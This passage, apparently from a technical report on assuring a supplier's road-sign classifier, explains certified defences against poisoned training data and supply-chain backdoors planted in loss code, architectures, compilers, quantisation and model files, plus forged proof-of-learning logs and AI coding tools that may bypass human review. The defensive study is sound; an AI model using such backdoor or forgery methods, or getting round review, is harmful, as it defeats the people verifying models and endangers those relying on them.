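Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 160 votes, "speed limit 80" gets 60, and other signs share the remaining 30. The attacker does best by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead of 100 by two each time. After 49 poisoned examples the score is at worst 111 to 109, and "stop" still wins. With 50, it can be 110 to 110. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the attacker may or may not win this one. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the guarantee is

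r = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. (With several rivals, the supplier uses the one that gives the smallest r.)

Altering a photograph counts as removing the old version and adding the new one. The new version may hash to a different part of the training data, so one alteration can affect two models. A guarantee that covers 49 additions or removals therefore covers only 24 alterations. If the attacker can change only labels, the supplier can assign photographs to parts by their images alone, so that each changed label affects only one model.

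### What partitioning costs

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least r. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and German road signs. The certified r is the value of r at which certified accuracy is 50%, and the training time is the total on a single graphics processor.

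| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified r | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

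Using more models allows a larger guarantee in principle, up to k/2, but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 100 models, each part of the road-sign data holds about 390 photographs, or nine for each type of sign. The models then make so many mistakes, and agree so little, that the guarantee shrinks from 20 to 4. Digits are easier, and a model can learn something useful about them from 20 examples.

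Even at the better setting, the road-sign classifier is wrong on 11% of ordinary photographs. The most accurate German-sign network in the 2026 verification competition, which presumably learned from undivided data, was wrong on less than 4%. The networks differ, so the seven-point gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by dividing the data. In return, the carmaker would get protection against 20 additions among 39,209 photographs, or 0.05%, on half of the test signs. For a car, that protection is not worth the lost accuracy unless the supplier has good reason to expect an attack that small.

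Levine and Feizi did much better against attackers who can change only labels. With 400 models, the vote was 95.8% accurate on road signs, and half the test photographs had a guarantee against 176 changed labels. All 400 models share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, so this guarantee holds only if those images are clean. It would not cover an attacker who adds stickered photographs, as in the running example.

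The general result may not leave much to improve. If a task takes n examples to learn, partitioning N examples can produce only about N/n competent models to vote on the output. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the supplier trains each model in the most data-efficient way.

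A guarantee for a clean photograph does not cover the same photograph with a sticker on it. But the car could count the votes on every frame, including those with stickers, and treat any answer with a small lead as doubtful. A large lead would mean that r poisoned examples had not decided the answer. Models trained without poisoned examples might still misread the stickered sign. The car would also have to run 50 networks instead of one.

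### Hiding the poison in noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the fixed parts with random changes to the data. The supplier trains many models, each on a different randomly altered version of the training set, and takes the most common answer. Levine and Feizi describe an early form that flips each training label with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, its designers could calculate the average vote directly, without training the ensemble.

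Random sampling is enough to show why this works. Say that each model learns from 100 images drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a set of 50,000 in which an attacker has altered 50. The chance that a sample contains no altered image is

(1 − 50/50,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so the attacker can influence at most 9.5% of the votes, whatever the alterations are. If "stop" leads by 70% to 20%, the worst case is 60.5% to 29.5%.

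Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also add noise to the sampled images, which helps if the attacker may change each image only slightly. Let d be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. One altered image in a sample can then change the model's answer with a probability of at most

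2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.5, this is 68% for d = 1 and 95% for d = 2. In the example, the attacker's influence falls from 9.5% of the votes to about 6.6% for d = 1, but only to 9.1% for d = 2. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on handwritten digits: the noise increased the guarantee substantially at d = 1 and hardly at all at d = 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white already gives d = 1. A yellow sticker that covers 16 pixels and raises the green value of each by 0.7 gives d = 2.8, so noise of this strength would be almost no help against it.

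The framework can cover both a change to the training images and a trigger in the test image in one guarantee. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, with changes to training and test images limited to d = 1, certified accuracy was over 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images (about 260). An earlier method that adds noise without sampling could certify nothing when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of them. Noise on the labels improved the guarantee only in tasks with two classes.

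The guarantee covers altered examples but not added or removed ones. It is also statistical, because the supplier estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models. Rose and Oprea used 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 to reach 99.9% confidence.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the people whose data go into a calculation. It requires the result to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, a randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

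P[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ B] + δ

for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set B of possible results. A method that barely reacts to one person's record also barely reacts to one poisoned example.

With δ = 0, changing r examples can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^(rε). If the probabilities of the two leading answers are p₁ and p₂, the first keeps its lead as long as

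r < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε)

For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guarantee covers up to 14 poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 1. A smaller ε needs more randomness in training, which tends to reduce accuracy. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can change the weights in a training step and adds random noise to the step. The probabilities are taken over that noise, so measuring them requires training more than one model.

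*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens this kind of bound by recording the smallest valid δ for every ε, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. This allows noise in training and noise on the test image to be combined into one guarantee against both a planted backdoor and its trigger, which the paper demonstrates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Treating additions and removals separately also gives stronger guarantees than treating them the same way.

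### Following the weights through training

All these methods change how the supplier trains, and most need many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single model that the supplier trains in the ordinary way. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every weight through each step of training, much as interval propagation carries limits through a finished network.

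For example, a weight might be trained on batches of 100 examples with a step size of 0.1, where the slope of the loss for any one example is assumed to lie between −1 and 1. Replacing one example in a batch then changes the average slope by at most 2/100, and the weight by at most 0.002. At the next step, the attacker may have poisoned another example, and the slopes of the clean examples are uncertain too, because they depend on the weight. The range of possible values for each weight therefore widens with each step. After training, the supplier checks whether every setting of the weights within these ranges gives the same answer for the photograph.

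This typically adds less computation than a second training run would take. However, the limits can become too wide to prove anything, partly because the method assumes the attacker can choose different worst examples for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get a useful guarantee. They also assume that the starting weights, data order and settings stay the same, so a guarantee for one seed does not apply to a model retrained with another.

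*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attack, all of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solution gives both the best possible attack and an exact limit on the damage. The researchers solved the problem for models with a single linear layer. On a set of 100 artificial data points, an hour of computing was enough to prove the worst case for up to five changed labels, but not for six, so exact certification of a road-sign network is still far from practical. The looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, which the researchers attribute to the small data sets.

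### Language models: fine-tuning but not pretraining

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) present what they believe are the first certificates against poisoned training data for models that generate text. They use partitioning and voting, with a separate vote to choose each token. Each vote depends on the tokens already chosen, so the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

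For text, a guarantee that nothing changes is often stricter than necessary, since a different first word may be harmless. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. In the vote of 160 to 60, an answer that nobody voted for needs 80 changes to reach a tie, compared with 50 for the runner-up.

Their largest test used a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights, on each. For half the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to get a different valid tool call. The models' vote chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples might do better, and the difference would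 be the accuracy lost by partitioning. Training took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, unless all 500 models ran in parallel.

Guarantees were much weaker when Ghitu and Wicker trained models on human preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. On average, simple voting certified that about the first six tokens would stay the same if one example changed, and less than one token if nine changed. The ensembles seem to resist at least one known attack better than the certificates guarantee. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned, far more than 20 voters could certify against, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and less than 6% on the ensembles.

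No certificate yet covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The 500 copies of OLMo all start from the same pretrained weights, so poison in the pretraining text could sway every vote at once. Extending the method to pretraining would leave each model with far less text. To withstand the 250 documents that were enough to poison a model in the experiments described earlier, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models, even if they all gave the same answer in the absence of poison. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, compared with 13 billion for the undivided text.

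### What a certificate takes for granted

A certificate guarantees only that the same training would have given the same answer without the poison. If most of the clean photographs show houses behind the stop signs, all 50 models may learn to rely on the houses. They will then agree even when they are wrong, and a unanimous vote gets the largest possible guarantee. The same happens if a labelling firm confuses two signs throughout the data set.

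The certificate also does not show that the amount of poison is below r. The supplier has to argue that from its records of who could contribute data and how much. Limits on how much each contributor can supply help an assessor check a claim such as "at most 20 poisoned photographs". If the amount of poison is above r, the certificate does not apply, and the attack may or may not succeed.

Finally, the proof assumes that the attacker can change the data but not the training program. Someone who altered that program could send one poisoned photograph to all 50 models, or change the code that counts the votes. Even if the supplier calculated the certificate correctly for the procedure its reviewers approved, the carmaker would not know whether that procedure produced the weights in the file.

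## Tampered training code, compilers and model files

In the third faulty version of the sign classifier, the design was sound and the photographs were clean, but the program that trained the model was not the one the supplier's engineers had approved. The build is only one of the places where someone could have changed the code. Several pieces of software handle the model between the supplier's repository, where the engineers keep their source code, and the answer "stop" in a moving car:

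| Stage | What an alteration could change | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies (outside libraries) | Anything the training program has permission to do | Nothing in the supplier's own code; a new version number or checksum, if someone recorded the old one |
| Data loader | Which photographs training uses, in what order and with which labels | Changed lines in the loader; no change in the stored data |
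| Loss computation | What training rewards | Changed lines in the loss code; slower training |
| Architecture definition | How the formula reacts to a pattern, whatever the weights | Extra layers or connections |
| Compiler | The instructions that run in the car | Clean source code and weights; extra machine code |
| Numerical conversion | The weights, through rounding | A model that passes its tests before conversion |
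| Saved file | The weights, or commands that run when a program opens the file | A checksum that doesn't match; a suspicious function call |
| Serving code | The photograph, the weights in memory or the answer | A clean model file; changed lines in the loader program |

A supplier that checks only its data and its own training script covers very little of this table.

### Clean data, altered training

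A training script of a few hundred lines may rely on libraries with hundreds of thousands of lines. Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and pretrained models it uses, and the same is probably true of outside code.

A tampered data loader can plant a backdoor without changing any data. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier attacks by the stage at which they enter a model, and one of them changes only the order in which training uses the examples. That attack's success rate averaged 45% and ranged from 16% to 91%, which is poor for a backdoor. But the data files stay the same, so their checksums still match and a search of the training set finds nothing.

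An attack on the loss computation is more reliable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that calculates the loss and left the rest of the training program alone. For each batch of clean images, their code makes copies that contain a trigger, gives them a false label, and adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = a · (loss on the clean batch) + b · (loss on the altered copies)

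Minimising the total loss trains the model on both its proper task and the backdoor. The effect is the same as data poisoning, but the poisoned images exist only briefly in the computer's memory. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

They tested it on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored model labelled 99% of images with a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". In another test, they made a model classify film reviews as positive if the text mentioned the director Ed Wood. This worked 98% of the time, while overall accuracy barely changed. Some ordinary reviews already mentioned him, so an attacker would not have to alter anything after training.

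A reviewer could find such code by reading it, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that manual review was the only defence in three popular code collections. The automated tests there checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. The extra calculations slow training down, but a supplier will notice only if it knows how long training should take. A better test would compare the loss and its slope on a stored batch with values from separately written code, though malicious code that activates only late in training could still pass.

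### Backdoors in the architecture

If the carmaker distrusted the supplier's weights, it could retrain the network from scratch on its own photographs. This would remove a backdoor stored in the weights, but not necessarily one in the architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks whose architecture contains a path that reacts to a trigger. Retraining leaves this path in place because it changes only the weights.

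According to Clifford and colleagues, this early version made models misclassify 89% of triggered images on average, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. A reviewer with the architecture definition has a fair chance of finding the path, because someone has to write it there as layers and connections. The reviewer still has to know what each connection is for, and modern architectures contain many unusual connections for good reasons.

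### Compilers and numerical conversion

A machine-learning compiler translates the formula and weights into instructions for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it adds a trigger detector to every model it compiles. The compiled model gives the attacker's answer if the detector finds the trigger, and the original model's answer otherwise. The attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs and had no effect on clean ones. It can work even when the supplier's data, training code, architecture and weights are all genuine.

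Testing the compiled model is very unlikely to expose the backdoor. A tester who knew the general form of the image trigger would still have 2³⁰⁰ possibilities to try. The simpler text trigger had about four million possibilities, but it did not occur once in Wikipedia. The machine code does contain evidence of the backdoor. In one language model, the trigger detector added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues think an examiner could find these lines if they knew the precise attack, but not in general.

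An unmodified compiler can cause trouble too, because it rearranges arithmetic to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example in which the compiler simplifies

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 to 0.1x + 0.2

A compiler may rewrite (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 as 0.1x + (0.3 − 0.1) so that it can calculate 0.3 − 0.1 in advance. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but in double-precision arithmetic with x = 1, the first gives 0.30000000000000004 and the second gives 0.3.

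Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for a compiled model. The strictest requires the same scores as the original model on every input, the second requires only the same label on every input, and the weakest requires the same label on a sample of tested inputs. They compiled three image classifiers with three compilers for two kinds of processor and ran 100 images through each of the 18 combinations. The labels always matched, so the compilers met the weakest standard, but they failed the strictest because the scores always differed slightly, by between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶.

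A difference of 10⁻⁶ can change the label if the two leading scores differ by less than that. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit this. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on their models, and four backdoor detectors found no backdoor. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the attack worked on essentially every triggered image, and the labels of clean images did not change. One version worked only with a particular combination of compiler and processor, which is another reason to test on the car's own hardware.

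They also searched 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public collection of models, and reported "natural triggers" in 31. They adjusted images until a model's two leading scores were almost equal, then kept the pixels that made the label flip after compilation at least 80% of the time when the rest of the image was filled with random values. The resulting triggers were large. The experiment shows that compilation can change the labels that untampered models assign, but it does not show that an attacker could use these patterns on ordinary photographs.

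Numerical conversion similarly makes the model in use differ from the one tested. Developers often quantise a model to save memory, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, such as 256. Clifford and colleagues cite backdoors that stay dormant at full precision and become active after quantisation, with success rates above 99%. Conversion can also cause accidental faults. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions 269 real models in the ONNX exchange format that leaked data between inputs processed together because their designers had misused a quantisation operator.

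### Model files that run code

The carmaker could be attacked just by loading a model file, before it classifies any photographs. Python programs commonly save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out as it loads the file. The instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a model saved this way can copy passwords or install a program as soon as someone opens it, even if nothing is wrong with its weights.

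Other formats can have the same weakness. The 2025 survey cites researchers who embedded shell commands (instructions to the operating system) in the SavedModel format of Google's TensorFlow library.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores only a description of each array of numbers (its name, shape, type and position in the file) followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run, so opening the file can't run malicious code. A backdoor in the weights is still loaded, because it consists of ordinary numbers.

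The weights also need a program that applies the formula, and many developers ship one with the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require users to run such code. It also cites a count of over 45,000 repositories on five platforms that include code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates this code from the rest of the user's computer. Safetensors therefore gives little protection to a buyer who also runs the code shipped with the model.

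The model running in a car can differ from the file that was inspected, even if that file was clean. Clifford and colleagues describe attacks that modify a compiled model directly or replace some of its weights in memory. If the weights are replaced in memory, the file on disk may still match its checksum, so an examiner would have to inspect the running system.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a suspect compiler's source code and compiling it again can fail to remove tampering, because another compiler has to do the compiling. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

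Programmers write the C compiler in C and use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson pointed out that a compiler can therefore retain something that is no longer in its source. For example, to add a symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes in the source that the symbol stands for character number 11 and compiles the compiler. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the compiled version already contains the definition and will pass it on to every later version.

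Thompson used the same trick for a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both. He compiled this version once and then restored the original source. From then on, the clean source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program from clean source.

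He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could equally use an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that changes are harder to detect at lower levels. Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out trusting almost any computer, since nobody builds an entire computer, including its chips, alone.

### Diverse double-compiling

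Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a practical reply from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose A is the compiled C compiler under suspicion, S is its published source code, and T is a different C compiler. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have come from compiling S with an identical copy of A, the examiner takes three steps:

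1. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. The result is C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B will usually contain different machine code, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if A is genuine, both do what S specifies, so they must produce the same output when they compile S. B outputs C and A outputs a copy of itself, so C must be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C will lack it and the two won't match, unless T inserted the same backdoor.

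If an earlier compiler built A, the examiner uses that compiler's source in the first step. Wheeler's method also requires compilation to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and T must handle every language feature that the source uses. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, provided that this code does not affect the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way.

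Wheeler proved the method correct under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. A match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source. Someone still has to check the source for malicious code, but that is usually much easier than checking machine code.

### How far this carries over to machine learning

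Thompson's attack perpetuates itself because the C compiler compiles its own source. Machine-learning compilers such as TVM compile models, and developers compile the source of TVM itself with an ordinary compiler. A tampered TVM therefore has no direct way to reinsert its backdoor when somebody rebuilds it from clean source. Wheeler's method carries over well to building TVM, because the supplier can use it on the underlying C compiler and then build TVM from reviewed source with that compiler.

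Checking that a compiled program matches its source doesn't help if the backdoor is in the source. Clifford and colleagues consider an attacker who contributes malicious code to a real compiler project, for example as support for a new chip. The check also doesn't help against the attack by Chen and colleagues, in which the compiler has not been tampered with and the fault lies in how its rounding interacts with the model's weights. Current methods for verifying compilers check mainly for logical errors and cover only a limited set of optimisations. Chen and colleagues say these methods cannot be applied directly to rounding differences.

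Training is harder to check this way. It resembles compilation, with the data as source code and the weights as the compiled program, so the equivalent check would be to train the classifier twice with independent software and compare the results. Wheeler's proof applies only if the results match bit for bit. Even two untampered runs of the same software may not match exactly, and runs of independently written software are less likely to.

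### Known incidents

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the sabotage had not affected its commercial models, and that online claims of more than 8,000 affected processors and over $10 million in losses were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan. This is the company's side of a legal dispute, but it illustrates that junior staff may have enough access to disrupt training.

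Clifford and colleagues cite a compromise of PyTorch, a machine-learning library downloaded over 15 million times in a month. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a library that PyTorch's test releases needed. The installer fetched the malicious package instead, which collected files and other information from users' computers.

In December 2024, two releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images, contained a hidden cryptocurrency miner. The attacker had compromised the project's automated build, so the code that users downloaded differed from the source code in the repository. This is the same kind of fault as in the third version of the sign classifier.

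In both package attacks, the attackers wanted data or computing power, not control over what a model learned. But code that can read a user's files during training could probably also alter the training. There is little evidence of real attacks on models through compilers. The 2025 survey credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed cases, but this is a single second-hand report.

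### Checks on the code path

The simplest safeguard against a dishonest insider is to require a second person to approve every change, whether to the training program, build scripts or settings. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) notes that many practitioners are unaware of the weaknesses specific to machine learning. In a 2026 test, code auditing missed a backdoor that Li and colleagues had planted in a model's code.

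AI programs that write code complicate the rule, because if a program writes a change and one engineer approves it, only one person has looked at it. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, warn that these programs can change dependencies, run code in build environments and introduce changes that may bypass human review. The programs can also recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker could register one of the invented names.

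Pinning dependencies means recording the exact version and checksum of every library, including those that other libraries need, so that the installer rejects anything else. A recorded checksum would have blocked the substitute package in the PyTorch case. Pinning gives no protection if the recorded version was already malicious, and it can leave known flaws in place until somebody updates the list.

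A reproducible build gives exactly the same program whenever someone compiles the same source under the recorded conditions. The supplier can have two teams build the training program on separate computers and compare the results bit for bit. The results will differ if an attacker has altered one of the builds, but not if both teams use the same compromised compiler, which is the case Wheeler's method addresses. Wheeler found that attempts to rebuild a program exactly often fail because organisations don't record everything that went into the original. Such a failure is not evidence of an attack, but the comparison is of no use until someone explains it.

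File scanners search model files for suspicious instructions without running them. Refusing every format that can run code is safer, because scanners can miss dangerous instructions they don't recognise, but scanning is useful for pickle files that the carmaker can't avoid. These scanners do not check the weights for backdoors.

Finally, the carmaker can use differential testing, which here means compiling the same weights with two unrelated compilers and comparing the outputs. A test on stored photographs will reveal a backdoor only if one of the photographs contains the trigger. Running both versions in the car would be more effective. If only one compiler is malicious, a sign bearing the trigger should make the outputs differ, and the car could treat that frame as doubtful. This roughly doubles the computation and would not detect a backdoor in the weights, because it would affect both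 versions in the same way.

Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. The carmaker would therefore obtain the architecture definition and the weights separately and compile the model with software it has checked. It would still have no direct access to the training program on the supplier's computers. A reproducible build can show that this program matches the approved source, but not that the supplier used it to produce the delivered weights.

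## Signatures, provenance records and proofs of training

The methods in this table supply more and more evidence of how the supplier produced the delivered weights:

| Method | What it establishes | What the carmaker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The files are the ones the signer released | The signer, and its control over its key |
| Provenance record | Which data, code and settings the supplier's systems recorded | The system that wrote the record |
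| Hardware attestation | Which program ran on a particular chip | The chip's maker and design |
| Re-running parts of the training | The recorded data and code lead to roughly these weights | The tolerance, and the choice of parts |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated procedure produced these weights from data the supplier had fixed in advance | Cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof |

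None of these methods would expose the houses behind the stop signs, nor would they expose the stickered photographs if the supplier's records list them as ordinary training data. They are useful because they tie the model to particular data and code. If someone then searches that data set for poison and finds none, the result applies to the delivered model, not just to a cleaner data set that the supplier shows to inspectors.

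### Signing a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. If the supplier delivers the classifier as a weights file, a settings file and a list of sign names, the steps are these:

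1. The supplier's signing program calculates a checksum, or hash, of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the supplier's private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The carmaker recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.

It matters that one signature covers all the files, because someone could relabel "stop" as "speed limit 80" by swapping two lines in the list of sign names, without changing the weights.

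The carmaker also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key and the signature will still verify. When the supplier signs through Sigstore, a public signing service, the carmaker therefore has to specify the signer's identity, and the organisation that vouches for it, in the verification command. With Sigstore, the supplier doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. Suppliers that prefer to use their own keys can keep them on a separate hardware device, according to the software's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format packs the manifest and its signature into a single file that accompanies the model.

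OpenSSF argues that signing is especially important because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that puts it into use. A signature protects the model as it passes between the two teams, for example if someone replaces the file on a download server. It does not protect against tampering before the model is signed, and all three faulty versions of the sign classifier would carry valid signatures. A signature also remains valid after the supplier discovers a fault, so the carmaker has to check separately that it has the current version.

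HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" it. The company has an interest in the specification's success, and it does not say how many models on those sites are signed.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

In a GitHub proposal, the developer ralphbean distinguishes a model's signature from two other records that can accompany the model. A SLSA provenance record describes how the model was built. A bill of materials lists its components, including training data sets, software libraries and any earlier model it started from.

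SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their records. At build level 1 a record exists, but the supplier's engineers could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so even someone who controls the training script cannot easily forge the record.

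For the third version of the classifier, a level 3 record could name the source code that the service actually compiled, so if somebody had substituted other code, the name would not match the version that reviewers approved. But if somebody had tampered with the compiler inside the build service, the program would be malicious even though the record was accurate.

A bill of materials is most useful after a component is found to be faulty or malicious. When the malicious package reached PyTorch users in 2022, a carmaker with a complete list could have looked up whether its supplier had used the affected release. But a list contains only the components that the supplier knows about and chooses to declare.

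Ralphbean also asks whether the model's signature should cover the hashes of the other records. If it does, nobody can remove an unfavourable record without breaking the signature, but the supplier has to sign again whenever it adds one, such as a later test report. Otherwise, records can be added or removed undetected. Banerjee and Aarne also want auditable records of which data a developer used and where that data came from, and consider this whole line of defence significantly underdeveloped.

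### Hardware attestation

Some processors can issue a signed report of what they run. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its administrator. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. If the training program also hashes the photographs it reads and the weights it writes, the signed report links the code, data and weights. The carmaker compares the program's hash with that of the approved version, a hash it can calculate itself if the build is reproducible.

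*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted hardware as fast but dependent on trust in the chip's vendor and in the implementation of the protected area. The hardware's attestation report also covers only what the chip or the program hashed. If a training program fetches an extra script from an ordinary disk mid-run, it needs to hash that script too.

### Why repeating the training gives different weights

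Repeating the training is another way to check the supplier's account. The supplier can easily record the data, code and seed, but rounding on parallel hardware still makes the runs differ.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then trained it again from the same starting weights with the same batches in the same order. They measured the distance between the two models' weights and compared it with the distance between two models trained from different starting weights on differently ordered data. The first distance was 95.5% of the second after the full run, and 0.1% of it when only a single step was repeated.

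Judged by its weights, then, a faithful repetition looked almost like an unrelated model. Each training step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous one left, so differences accumulate. If each step increased them by only 0.02%, 78,000 steps would multiply them by about six million.

Programming libraries offer "deterministic" versions of some operations. These cut the distance to 56.9%, but they required much more computation and lowered accuracy by over one percentage point. They didn't help on a larger network, probably because they didn't cover its main source of randomness.

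### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Since single steps are almost repeatable, Jia and colleagues proposed checking short stretches of the run. In their scheme, proof-of-learning, the supplier saves the weights every k steps as a checkpoint. It also logs the settings, the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples, and publishes a signed, encrypted copy of the log. A verifier then does the following:

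1. Test whether the starting weights look random. (If the supplier started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.)
2. Load a checkpoint and repeat the next k steps with the logged batches.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the supplier's next checkpoint, and accept the stretch if it is no more than a tolerance δ.

The tolerance must be larger than the differences that hardware causes and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forged log contains sudden jumps.

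Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind: settling who owns a model, and checking work done by untrusted computers. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon found a way to forge one with less, which *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes. Suppose that the starting and final weights are 1 unit apart and δ is 0.01. The forger places 200 false checkpoints on a straight line between them, 0.005 apart, then alters the training images so that training on them hardly moves the weights. A verifier who repeats a stretch of training ends up about 0.005 from the next checkpoint, which is within δ, and accepts the stretch.

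Fang and colleagues, who include several of the original designers, found that this forgery works only if the tolerance is large, and that a verifier can block it by checking shorter stretches of training. They also report building forgeries that work under many settings with a fraction of the computation needed before. They argue that nobody can yet choose the best tolerance, because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects training. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can also make it check stretches that will pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version will not be possible until researchers better understand how deep networks learn.

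Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Later versions divide the error by how far the weights moved. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are neighbouring checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, the error becomes
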